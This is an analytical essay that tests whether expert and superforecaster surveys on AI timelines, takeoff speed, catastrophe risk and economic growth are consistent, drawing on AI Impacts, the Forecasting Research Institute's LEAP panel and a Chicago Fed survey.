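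A combined date of 2073 is a reasonable summary for someone who needs a single number, but it hides the conflict between the answers about HLMI and those about occupations. A respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 does not become more consistent when someone else's answer about occupations moves the group's date to 2073. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", and that description has some merit when the question is whether experts' beliefs are consistent.

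### What researchers expect after HLMI

Each participant in 2023 also received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. Those who received the first rated how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

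For the other two questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They estimated the chance that machine intelligence would then dramatically increase the worldwide rate of technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten", and the chance that there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. For each question, they gave one probability for the first two years after HLMI and another for the first thirty.

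| Question | People | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback argument is broadly correct | 299 | About even (41–60%) |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 298 | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years | 298 | 80% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions within 2 years | 282 | 10% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions within 30 years | 282 | 60% |

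Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. Opinion on the argument for one was fairly evenly spread: 29% rated it likely or quite likely, and 47% rated it unlikely or quite unlikely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 29% and 50% for 2016.

By 2023 researchers expected HLMI 14 years earlier than they had in 2016, but the medians in the table were the same, except that the last had risen from 50% to 60%. This stability is odd because many of the possible reasons for an earlier date would also change the lag. Their effects could have cancelled out, but it seems at least as likely that most people answered the takeoff question without thinking about their HLMI date.

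The takeoff answers are roughly consistent. The 50% chance of a tenfold acceleration within five years lies between the 20% chance for two years and the 80% chance for thirty. If the chance rose steadily between those two points, though, it would be only about 26% at five years. To reach 50%, half of the increase would have to come in the first three of those twenty-eight years. Researchers could also think that companies and laboratories would need some years after HLMI before AI was doing nearly all the research, in which case the five years would start later than HLMI.

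It is harder to explain why researchers gave dramatically faster progress within thirty years an 80% chance but vastly better machines only 60%. Large numbers of human-level AI researchers might speed up technology without any of them being superhuman, so the first could happen without the second. But the second question also counts machines that are vastly cheaper than people. If technology improved ten times as fast for just five years, it would make fifty years of ordinary progress, and it would be surprising if AI didn't become vastly cheaper to run. An acceleration that started late, perhaps 28 years after HLMI, would leave less time for this.

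The FAOL date makes the answers look much stranger. If HLMI arrives in 2047 and technological progress becomes ten times faster by 2077, the 39 years from then until 2116, the median FAOL date, would bring about 390 years of progress at the old pace. The researchers' median answers therefore seem to imply that machines could do every task in 2047, but that several centuries' worth of invention would follow before it was even feasible for them to do every job. But combining separate medians can make consistent beliefs look contradictory, so a fair test has to use probabilities.

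### Testing the takeoff answers against the dates

Machines that are vastly better than humans at all professions should be able to do every occupation. So if HLMI arrives by some year t, and such machines follow within thirty years, FAOL must have arrived by t + 30. Here the lag is the time from HLMI to the vastly better machines:

P(FAOL by t + 30) ≥ P(HLMI by t, and lag ≤ 30 years)

This test is more lenient than comparing HLMI with FAOL directly, because it doesn't require assuming that machines able to do every task can also do every job, and it allows thirty years for the machines to improve.

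AI Impacts asked about the date and the lag separately, so the published results don't include an estimate of the right-hand side, the chance that HLMI arrives by t and the lag is thirty years or less. But if the chance of such a lag is 60%, the right-hand side must be at least the chance of HLMI by t minus 40 percentage points. If the date and the lag are independent, it is 60% of the chance of HLMI by t.

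The table uses the published points on the HLMI curve, including two that Adamczewski reports (20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110). The FAOL figures are linear interpolations between 20% in 2051, 50% in 2116 and 80% in 2843.

| HLMI by | Chance | Lowest possible chance of vastly better machines 30 years later | Chance if date and lag have no link | FAOL 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% | 6% | 23% |
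| 2031 | 20% | 0% | 12% | 25% |
| 2047 | 50% | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| 2110 | 80% | 40% | 48% | 51% |

The researchers' answers pass in every row, but in the last two rows they pass by only two or three points if the date and the lag are independent. The real FAOL curve probably lies slightly above the straight lines because it flattens over time, and this would widen the margin.

However, the no-link column leaves out some of the ways that vastly better machines could exist by 2077, such as HLMI arriving in 2060 and the lag lasting ten years. If the chance of the lag being over rises steadily from 10% after two years to 60% after thirty, and the chance of HLMI rises in a straight line between its published points, these cases add about five percentage points. That makes the chance of vastly better machines by 2077 about 35%, which is higher than the 32% for FAOL, so the answers now narrowly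 fail. Smoother curves through the same points bring the two figures about level, so the result is too close to call.

Some of the raw answers allow a version of the test that doesn't need curves fitted to the dates. In the fixed-years format, people gave the chance of HLMI within 20 years and the chance of FAOL within 50, which are thirty years apart. The last row uses the fixed-probabilities format, where the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was also 20 years. For FAOL, that row uses linear interpolation between a 10% chance after 40 years and a 50% chance after 70.

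| Answers used | HLMI within 20 years | Lowest possible chance of vastly better machines within 50 years | Chance if no link | FAOL within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years, average | 35% | 0% | 21% | 25% |
| Fixed years, median | 30% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Fixed probabilities, median | 50% | 10% | 30% | 23% |

All three rows satisfy the lowest possible figure, so none is necessarily contradictory. If the lag is independent of the date HLMI arrives, the averages pass and both sets of medians fail. The averages also fail once the calculation includes cases where HLMI arrives in 20 to 40 years and a shorter lag follows. Assuming the same steady rise in the lag's probability, the chance of vastly better machines within 50 years becomes about 29%, compared with 25% for FAOL.

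Someone could hold the median fixed-years beliefs consistently, but only if she believed that a later arrival brings a faster takeoff. If she gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 50, she can give a lag of 30 years or less at most a 33% chance when HLMI arrives within 20 years. To keep her overall chance of such a lag at 60%, she must give it at least a 71% chance when HLMI arrives later. An overhang of unused chips could be a reason to expect this, but there is no sign that the typical participant had it in mind.

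Two weaknesses in the data make the close results even harder to interpret. The published date curves are averages, but the 60% is a median because no average was published for the lag. If the average chance of a short lag were below 60%, as it easily could be, the answers would fit better. The lag figure also comes from only 282 people, so a different random sample might have changed it enough to reverse a result that depends on two or three points.

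Multiplying a group's averages can also mislead, even if no member thinks the date and the lag are linked. The product is too low if people who expect HLMI soon also tend to expect a short lag, and too high if they tend to expect a long one. By chance, about 170 people should have received both the HLMI date question and the question about vastly better machines, and their individual answers could show which is the case.

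The wording of the questions may also explain part of the apparent inconsistency. Researchers were asked to assume no major disruption to science when answering about HLMI, so without that assumption their estimated chance of HLMI by 2047 may be below 50%. Also, a machine that was vastly more capable than a surgeon but more expensive would meet the takeoff question's criterion without counting toward FAOL, although this matters little if HLMI has already made machines cheaper than people at every task.

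The clearest inconsistency in this evidence is between the forecasts for two arrival milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). If HLMI implies FAOL, the group's probabilities for 2047 are inconsistent by 33 percentage points, whatever respondents believe about takeoff. The takeoff answers conflict slightly with the FAOL dates under some assumptions, and do not conflict with the HLMI dates.

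### An earlier survey that asked everyone both questions

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey avoided one of these problems because the same people answered both questions. The median respondent gave the survey's looser version of HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median chance that machines would greatly surpass every human at most professions was 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty. The 2023 medians for vastly better machines were similar, at 10% and 60%, even though AI had changed a lot in the intervening decade.

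The earlier medians give HLMI a 90% chance by 2075 and superintelligence a 75% chance of following within thirty years. Someone who held both medians would have to give superintelligence at least a 65% chance by 2105. The 2023 curve gives FAOL only about a 45% chance by then. The first group's answers therefore imply that vastly superhuman machines are likelier by 2105 than the second group considered machines that can do every job. The groups and definitions differ, and the first group's definition required machines to excel at only most professions, but the contrast shows that the word "occupation" may have had a large effect on the later answers.

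Müller and Bostrom's data are enough to estimate the date each respondent's answers imply for superintelligence, but not to test whether that person would have accepted it. Any date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is consistent with any lag between HLMI and superintelligence. To find a contradiction, they would have needed a third answer from the same people, such as the chance of superintelligence by 2070.

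## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: dates, scenarios and expected impact

Müller and Bostrom's respondents never gave the third answer that could have exposed a contradiction, and nobody asked them for it later. The Forecasting Research Institute can ask its respondents follow-up questions, because its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in June 2025, asks the same people five or six questions about once a month.

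*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answer the surveys. The institute looked for experts a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited AI researchers and people who had worked on leading models. It pays each expert $2,000 a year and awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as AI Impacts' questionnaire takes.

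About 28% of the people who joined had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those the institute invited. Another difference was that 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed.

Because the institute knows who gave each answer, it can match an expert's date for AGI with the risks or economic growth they forecast in another month. It can also see whether an expert who changes one answer changes the other, and how much their answers vary when they have no reason to change them.

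The panel has repeated one question so far, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists assign probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at Level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at Level 8 (the century), the Industrial Revolution is at Level 9 (the millennium), and the rise of humans is at Level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the question in both summer 2025 and Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

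Many individual forecasts changed by more than these small rises suggest. Between the two waves, 15% of participants raised their forecast, and 11% lowered it, by more than a whole level. Some may have had good reasons, but random error of the kind Costello and Watts describe would also move forecasts in both directions. A survey that asked everyone only once couldn't have revealed that error.

The institute's posts mostly give averages and medians, however, so outsiders can test only the group's answers.

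### Why the median date for AGI is later than 2050

In Wave 8 the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it comes, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The post's heading on this result gives the median as 2050, so a hurried reader would conclude that experts think AGI is as likely as not by then. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives the overall chances:

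| Panel agrees that AGI exists by | Assuming it agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the published points puts this in 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall median is later than 2047.

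The conversion is approximate because it multiplies one median by another. An expert who doubts that AGI will come this century probably also expects it to come late if it does. The institute could get exact figures by multiplying each person's own answers before taking the median.

The post gives two definitions of AGI. The main text defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote defines it as the first commercial system to beat "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote's definition requires higher performance, but it has no cost limit and would allow an AI to fail at a few whole occupations, so either definition could be met first.

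The choice of definition matters for takeoff, because an AI that beats the best humans at most non-physical work is already close to superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it. The time from AGI to superintelligence should therefore be shorter under the footnote's definition of AGI than under the main text's.

Both definitions exclude physical work, yet the overall median is about ten years later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023 for HLMI, which includes physical work. The two groups of respondents differ, and the LEAP question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived. Some experts may expect that agreement to come years after AGI itself.

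### Comparing AGI dates with expected impact

Answers from the same wave can be used to check whether the dates fit the expected consequences. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at Level 8, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10, so the two highest levels together get 35%. But the chance of AGI by 2040 is only about 22%, based on linear interpolation between the published points.

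AI would need to have a good chance of reaching Level 9 without AGI for both figures to be right. How good depends on how likely AGI would be to have such an impact by 2040:

| Chance of Level 9 or 10 if AGI exists by 2040 | Chance needed if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 75% | 24% |
| 50% | 31% |

An expert could easily believe any of these pairs. The printing press is one of the institute's examples of a technology of the millennium, though it didn't replace anyone's intellect. One panellist argued in the first wave that AI could rival the press by giving ordinary people intelligence, as printing gave them information. AI could do that without outperforming 90% of lawyers and accountants.

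The Level 10 forecast is harder to reconcile with the dates. Level 10 means an event that "alters the fate of the planet", and it is hard to see how AI could cause one by 2040 without something like AGI. If AGI is necessary, the 11% chance of Level 10 must fall entirely within the 22% chance that AGI has arrived by then. Experts would then be saying that AGI, if it arrives in time, has a 50% chance of altering the fate of the planet by the end of 2040. For an AGI that came early, the chance would have to be higher than 50%, because one that arrived in 2039 would have very little time. So a panel with a median date in the 2050s may also expect that, if AGI came early, it would have enormous effects within a few years.

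However, these calculations mix averages with medians. The institute reports medians for AGI, but it reports averages for the Richter Scale because the probabilities of all levels must add up to 100%, and medians might not. When a few people give much higher probabilities than everyone else, the average is above the median, and LEAP's members disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

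Comparing a median with an average could explain most of the gap. Suppose five experts give AGI by 2040 chances of 5%, 10%, 22%, 40% and 70%, and each thinks an impact of Level 9 or 10 is five percentage points more likely than that. The median for AGI is 22% and the average for impact is 34%, very close to the panel's figures, even though each expert's own gap is only five points. If we used the average for AGI instead, it would be 29%, and Level 10 would need to follow in only 37% of futures with AGI, down from half.

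A high level on the scale also needn't mean explosive growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and it can draft novels that a mainstream publisher would accept. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best human minds. It does years of research in days, weeks or months, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and manages companies.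 Robots can fix the plumbing in any home.

Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid-progress scenario and a 28% chance for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. But the institute had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

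A share of the vote is different from a probability. A candidate who is almost certain to win an election may expect only 55% of the vote. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by another user, titotal, distinguished three questions that the paper had mixed up. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if rapid progress happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. For the question about shares, suppose she expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't.

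| Where it appeared | Question | Her best answer |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's main text | How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| A footnote | How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| The survey | What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 36% |

Even the 36% for the share depends on how the institute scores the answers. It is the best answer if the penalty is the square of the error, as titotal reports it was. If the penalty were the size of the error, she should answer 20%, the share she considers most likely. Few people would work this out during a survey, especially when the question is more than three pages long.

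The error matters more when inferring experts' own probabilities from their answers. If experts answered the question as written and expected the panel to behave as in the example, an answer of 23% would mean they thought rapid progress was only about 4% likely. If they expected 10% of panellists to choose wrongly whether or not progress was rapid, the same answer would imply a probability of 16%. If they ignored the wording and gave their own probability, that probability would be 23%. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, has said he misread the question, and titotal doubts that he was the only one.

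The institute chose this wording because it can count votes, whereas it could not score a direct forecast if people in 2030 disagreed about whether progress had been rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, also argued that an expert who would call any future "rapid" can still give a useful answer, because he can predict what his peers will say. He added that the paper's main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so this one question has little effect on them.

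titotal accepted much of this, but replied that a forecast of the vote can't separate an expert's view of AI from her view of the panel. She might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or because she thinks panellists choose at random. The institute corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and then adding a question about the vote that the institute can score. That would have cost panellists a minute or two, and it would have given the one number that a test of consistency needs.

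Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario is too optimistic, mainly because its robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Murphy and colleagues had told panellists to choose the best overall match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. But people tend to divide their answers evenly among the options listed, so adding a less capable scenario might have reduced the share given to "rapid".

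### Scenarios, dates and risks

The correction removes a conflict with the AGI dates. The rapid scenario more or less guarantees AGI as the main text of the Wave 8 post defines it. The scenario requires AI that can compete with the best workers and costs no more than they do, whereas AGI need only beat 90% of professionals and can cost five times as much. Rapid progress by 2030 therefore can't be more likely than AGI by 2039, which gets about 20%. The paper first reported 23%, which exceeds this limit even though AGI has nine more years to arrive.

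If the true figure is 4%, there is no inconsistency. If it is 16%, experts would have to think that most of the chance of AGI by 2039 falls before 2031, which is odd but possible. The comparison is also between an average from 2025 and medians from 2026. In addition, the world could resemble the rapid scenario more than the moderate one without fully matching it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for dates for the rapid scenario in Wave 8, but its post on the wave doesn't include them. Those dates would make a better test, because the same people dated AGI in the same survey. The rapid scenario includes skilled robots, so its dates should be no earlier than those for AGI.

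Forecasts of catastrophe provide an indirect check on how likely experts think rapid progress is. In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for slow and rapid progress by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall figures:

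| AI catastrophe by | With slow progress | With rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |

The overall chance has to be a weighted average of the chances in each scenario. If moderate progress is as dangerous as slow progress, rapid progress must have a probability of 24% to produce the overall figure for 2030, and 25% for 2050. If moderate progress is more dangerous, the probability of rapid progress must be lower. For example, if moderate progress has a 49% chance and its danger is halfway between the other two, rapid progress would have almost no probability.

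The risk forecasts are therefore consistent with any probability of rapid progress up to about 25%. They pass the test, but the test is weak, and medians need not follow the rule exactly. The test would be much stronger if panellists also gave the risk under moderate progress and the probability of each scenario.

### Forecasts about AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute devoted Wave 4, in November and December 2025, to the idea that AI could set off an explosion of progress by improving AI, and reported the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The answers describe steady growth. The median expert expected the value of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee in 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040, which is growth of about 7% a year until 2030 and 5% a year after that. Experts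 also expected people with no more than a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the biggest technology companies through 2040, roughly the same as in 2025.

If AI took over AI research, a company could replace many of its researchers or make them far more productive, and its value per employee would probably rise much faster. But the forecasts can still be consistent with a belief in a fast takeoff. The panel gives AGI only about a 22% chance by 2040, so a median forecast for that year describes a world without it. The engineer's prediction of an ordinary 2040 may also have been a median forecast.

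More surprisingly, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. That is $2 billion per employee, a hundred times what experts expected at top AI companies in 2030. The chance of AGI by the end of 2032 must be below 20%, so at least 30 of the 50 percentage points must come from futures without AGI. Experts must therefore think such companies are at least 38% likely even if AGI hasn't arrived.

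This is possible if investors pay for what they hope a company will become, or if the company relies on contractors, who don't count as employees. Some panellists attributed the high valuations of AI companies to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise revenue without adding staff, which would be early evidence of the kind of AI that could speed up research.

Experts expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. A larger stock of chips could make takeoff faster, but none of the Wave 4 questions that the institute highlights, including this one, is about how much faster AI would improve once it did the research.

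METR and the institute put that question directly to 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters in a separate pilot study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). They asked participants to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast, with each year bringing about as much improvement as the three years up to GPT-5. Eighteen people are too few to represent the field. But if LEAP's members answered the same question for several possible dates, the institute would know how each member links arrival to takeoff, and wouldn't have to infer it from company valuations.

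### Consistent forecasts can still miss

In Wave 8 the institute also asked the panel to forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey began, the best AI had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
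|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The experts' two answers fit together only if progress slows sharply. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach 8 hours around September 2027. If it doesn't get there until 2030, each doubling after 2026 takes between two and a half and just over three years. An expert might expect such a slowdown because of a shortage of chips or good training data. It seems at least as likely that people continued the trend when asked about the next eight months, but reasoned differently when asked for a year.

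On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In their near-term forecast, the experts had expected AI to take until December to get slightly further.

The forecasts about mathematics were coherent but did worse. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The seven problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and people had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000. The probabilities rise with time, as they should, and don't conflict with the AGI dates. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

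An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't prove that the forecast was poor. Some panellists also thought the prize rules almost ruled out 2027, whatever AI could do, because the rules require at least two years between publication and payment. Others doubted that the current kind of AI could produce the necessary ideas.

Several of the panel's forecasts were too low, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the panel's forecasts, including his own as a member, with what happened. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the median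 forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. That score is imprecise because it comes from solving 5 of 15 problems, but Todd reports that the best score reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He explains that he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions that have known answers and having new insights. This belief about how one milestone leads to another was coherent, so checking his probabilities for consistency would not have revealed the mistake.

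Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. If a forecaster had assumed that such effects would closely follow AI's abilities, correcting her forecast of those abilities could have made her economic forecast worse.

How far panel members should now move their AGI dates depends on how strongly they linked a Millennium solution to early AGI. An expert who matched the medians gave AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and a Millennium solution a 10% chance by 2027. If she thought the solution was 25% likely if AGI arrived by 2039 and 6.25% likely otherwise (10% overall), she should raise her chance of AGI by 2039 to 50% now that the solution exists. If she thought it was 10% likely either way, she should stay at 20%.

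The institute can ask her for a new date, but to judge whether that date is consistent with her old beliefs, it would need to know how strongly she linked the two events before September. If it asks about the link only now, she can give whichever answer justifies the date she prefers.

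## Early AI with modest effects: growth forecasts conditional on fast progress

Many people now expect AGI within about ten years but don't expect it to change much for a long time afterwards. In her Planned Obsolescence post, Ajeya Cotra suspects this combination is common among people who aren't worried about AI. A decade ago, she writes, people who argued about AI's dangers disagreed about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century away. Now even many sceptics give early dates, and she thinks the main remaining disagreement is about how long AI will then take to transform the physical world. Some people expect that AGI, like earlier inventions, will keep economic growth at about 2% a year, or perhaps raise it by half a percentage point.

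Cotra has no survey to support this, but she explains why the difference matters. The first country to build AGI could impose its will on everyone else if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but its lead would stay at about six months if AGI barely sped up research.

Some people who expect AGI to arrive early but have modest effects may have a weak definition of AGI. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the think tank FAI, reports that some FAI scholars believe coding systems like Claude Code already count as AGI, although a fully reliable AI remote worker is still some way off. By that definition, we already have AGI, and growth is still ordinary. The two beliefs need more explanation if AGI means AI that can do everything a scientist does. Cotra thinks that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect that milestone to come later.

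### What economists expect from rapid progress

A survey can avoid the problem of definitions by describing what AI can do and then asking what would follow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports a survey of this kind, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 2.5% of the invited experts ended up in the sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers.

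Participants read the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that LEAP's panellists had read. A capability counted only if AI could do the job as reliably as a professional and at no greater cost, whether or not anyone used it. The survey asked how likely each scenario was to be the one a panel of experts would choose most often in 2030. This wording avoids confusing a scenario's probability with its share of the vote. But the question displayed LEAP's earlier forecasts, which may have influenced the answers.

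The table shows the average probability of each scenario and the median forecasts of annual growth in US output after inflation. The last column weights the three scenario forecasts by their probabilities.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economists: probability** | 39% | 47% | 14% | | |
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
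| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| **AI experts: probability** | 38% | 46% | 16% | | |
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. So the median economist expects almost no change in growth overall, and expects only about one extra percentage point if AI can surpass the best human minds by 2030. Even 15 years after that, the forecast is 3.5%, which would double output in 20 years instead of 28. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. No group's median was close to the 30% growth that some economists have discussed as a possible result of advanced AI.

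### Whether the scenario forecasts fit the overall one

If these growth forecasts were averages, the law of total probability would require the last two columns to match. The economists' figures match almost exactly. The AI experts' figures for 2045–2049 differ by 0.7 percentage points, but the forecasts are medians, which don't have to match. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 16% chance, and expects 20% growth if it happens and 2.5% if progress is slow or moderate. Her median forecast would be about 2.5%, but her average would be 5.3%.

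Most of the economists probably didn't see a serious chance of explosive growth, although a median of 2.5% would allow for one. The survey also asked for a growth rate that they thought had only a 10% chance of being exceeded, and the median answer for 2045–2049 was 7%, even assuming rapid progress.

The researchers are partly responsible for the good fit. They contacted experts whose answers looked inconsistent and invited them to make changes. If an expert's overall growth forecast for a period was still outside the range of her three scenario forecasts, they dropped her growth forecasts for that period. They also compared overall forecasts with weighted averages of the scenario forecasts, but this check was extremely lenient. An expert with an overall forecast of 2.5% would fail only if her scenario forecasts averaged more than 15%. The corrections made little difference to the group medians.

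A stricter test compares how uncertain people are about growth overall with how uncertain they are about growth if AI progress is rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and thinks growth could then be anywhere from 0% to 10% can't also be 80% sure that growth will be between 2% and 3%. When Karger and colleagues fitted curves to the growth forecasts for 2045–2049, about 16% of economists, 9% of superforecasters and 40% of the public were inconsistent in this way, though poor fits may explain some of these cases.

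LEAP's panellists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, yet both groups forecast 2.5% growth for 2025–2029. This is consistent with their other answers, since moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises the main survey's growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. Economists who think AI's capabilities matter so little for growth can change their minds about when advanced AI will arrive without changing their economic forecasts much.

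### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

People who forecast different growth rates may disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI will do to the economy. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published forecasts and concluded that the disagreement was mainly about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They combined the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 into one distribution and divided its variance, a standard measure of spread, into four parts:

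| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

The last share is tiny because economists think the choice of scenario makes little difference to growth. The middle half of economists' estimates of the chance of rapid progress runs from about 7% to 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that disagreement changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If economists had expected it to add 20 points, the same disagreement would have changed the overall forecast by 2.7 points. But the middle half of growth forecasts that assume rapid progress runs from 2.9% to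 4.5%.

The two conclusions can therefore both be right. Cunningham compared forecasts by people who had different kinds of AI in mind, while Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions. Even then, some economists departed from the description of the rapid scenario, mostly by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Their growth forecasts are for a weaker kind of AI than that scenario describes.

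There are also signs of a link between the two beliefs. Economists who thought rapid progress was relatively likely expected it to bring 4.0% growth in 2045–2049, compared with 3.3% among the others. About a quarter of economists expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 if progress is rapid. This group also expected far fewer people to be in work or looking for it in 2050 (47% of adults, compared with 58% among the rest), so they seem to have been imagining a different kind of economy.

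### What could keep growth modest

When economists explained why such powerful technology would bring only modest growth, they most often pointed to slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, climate change, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

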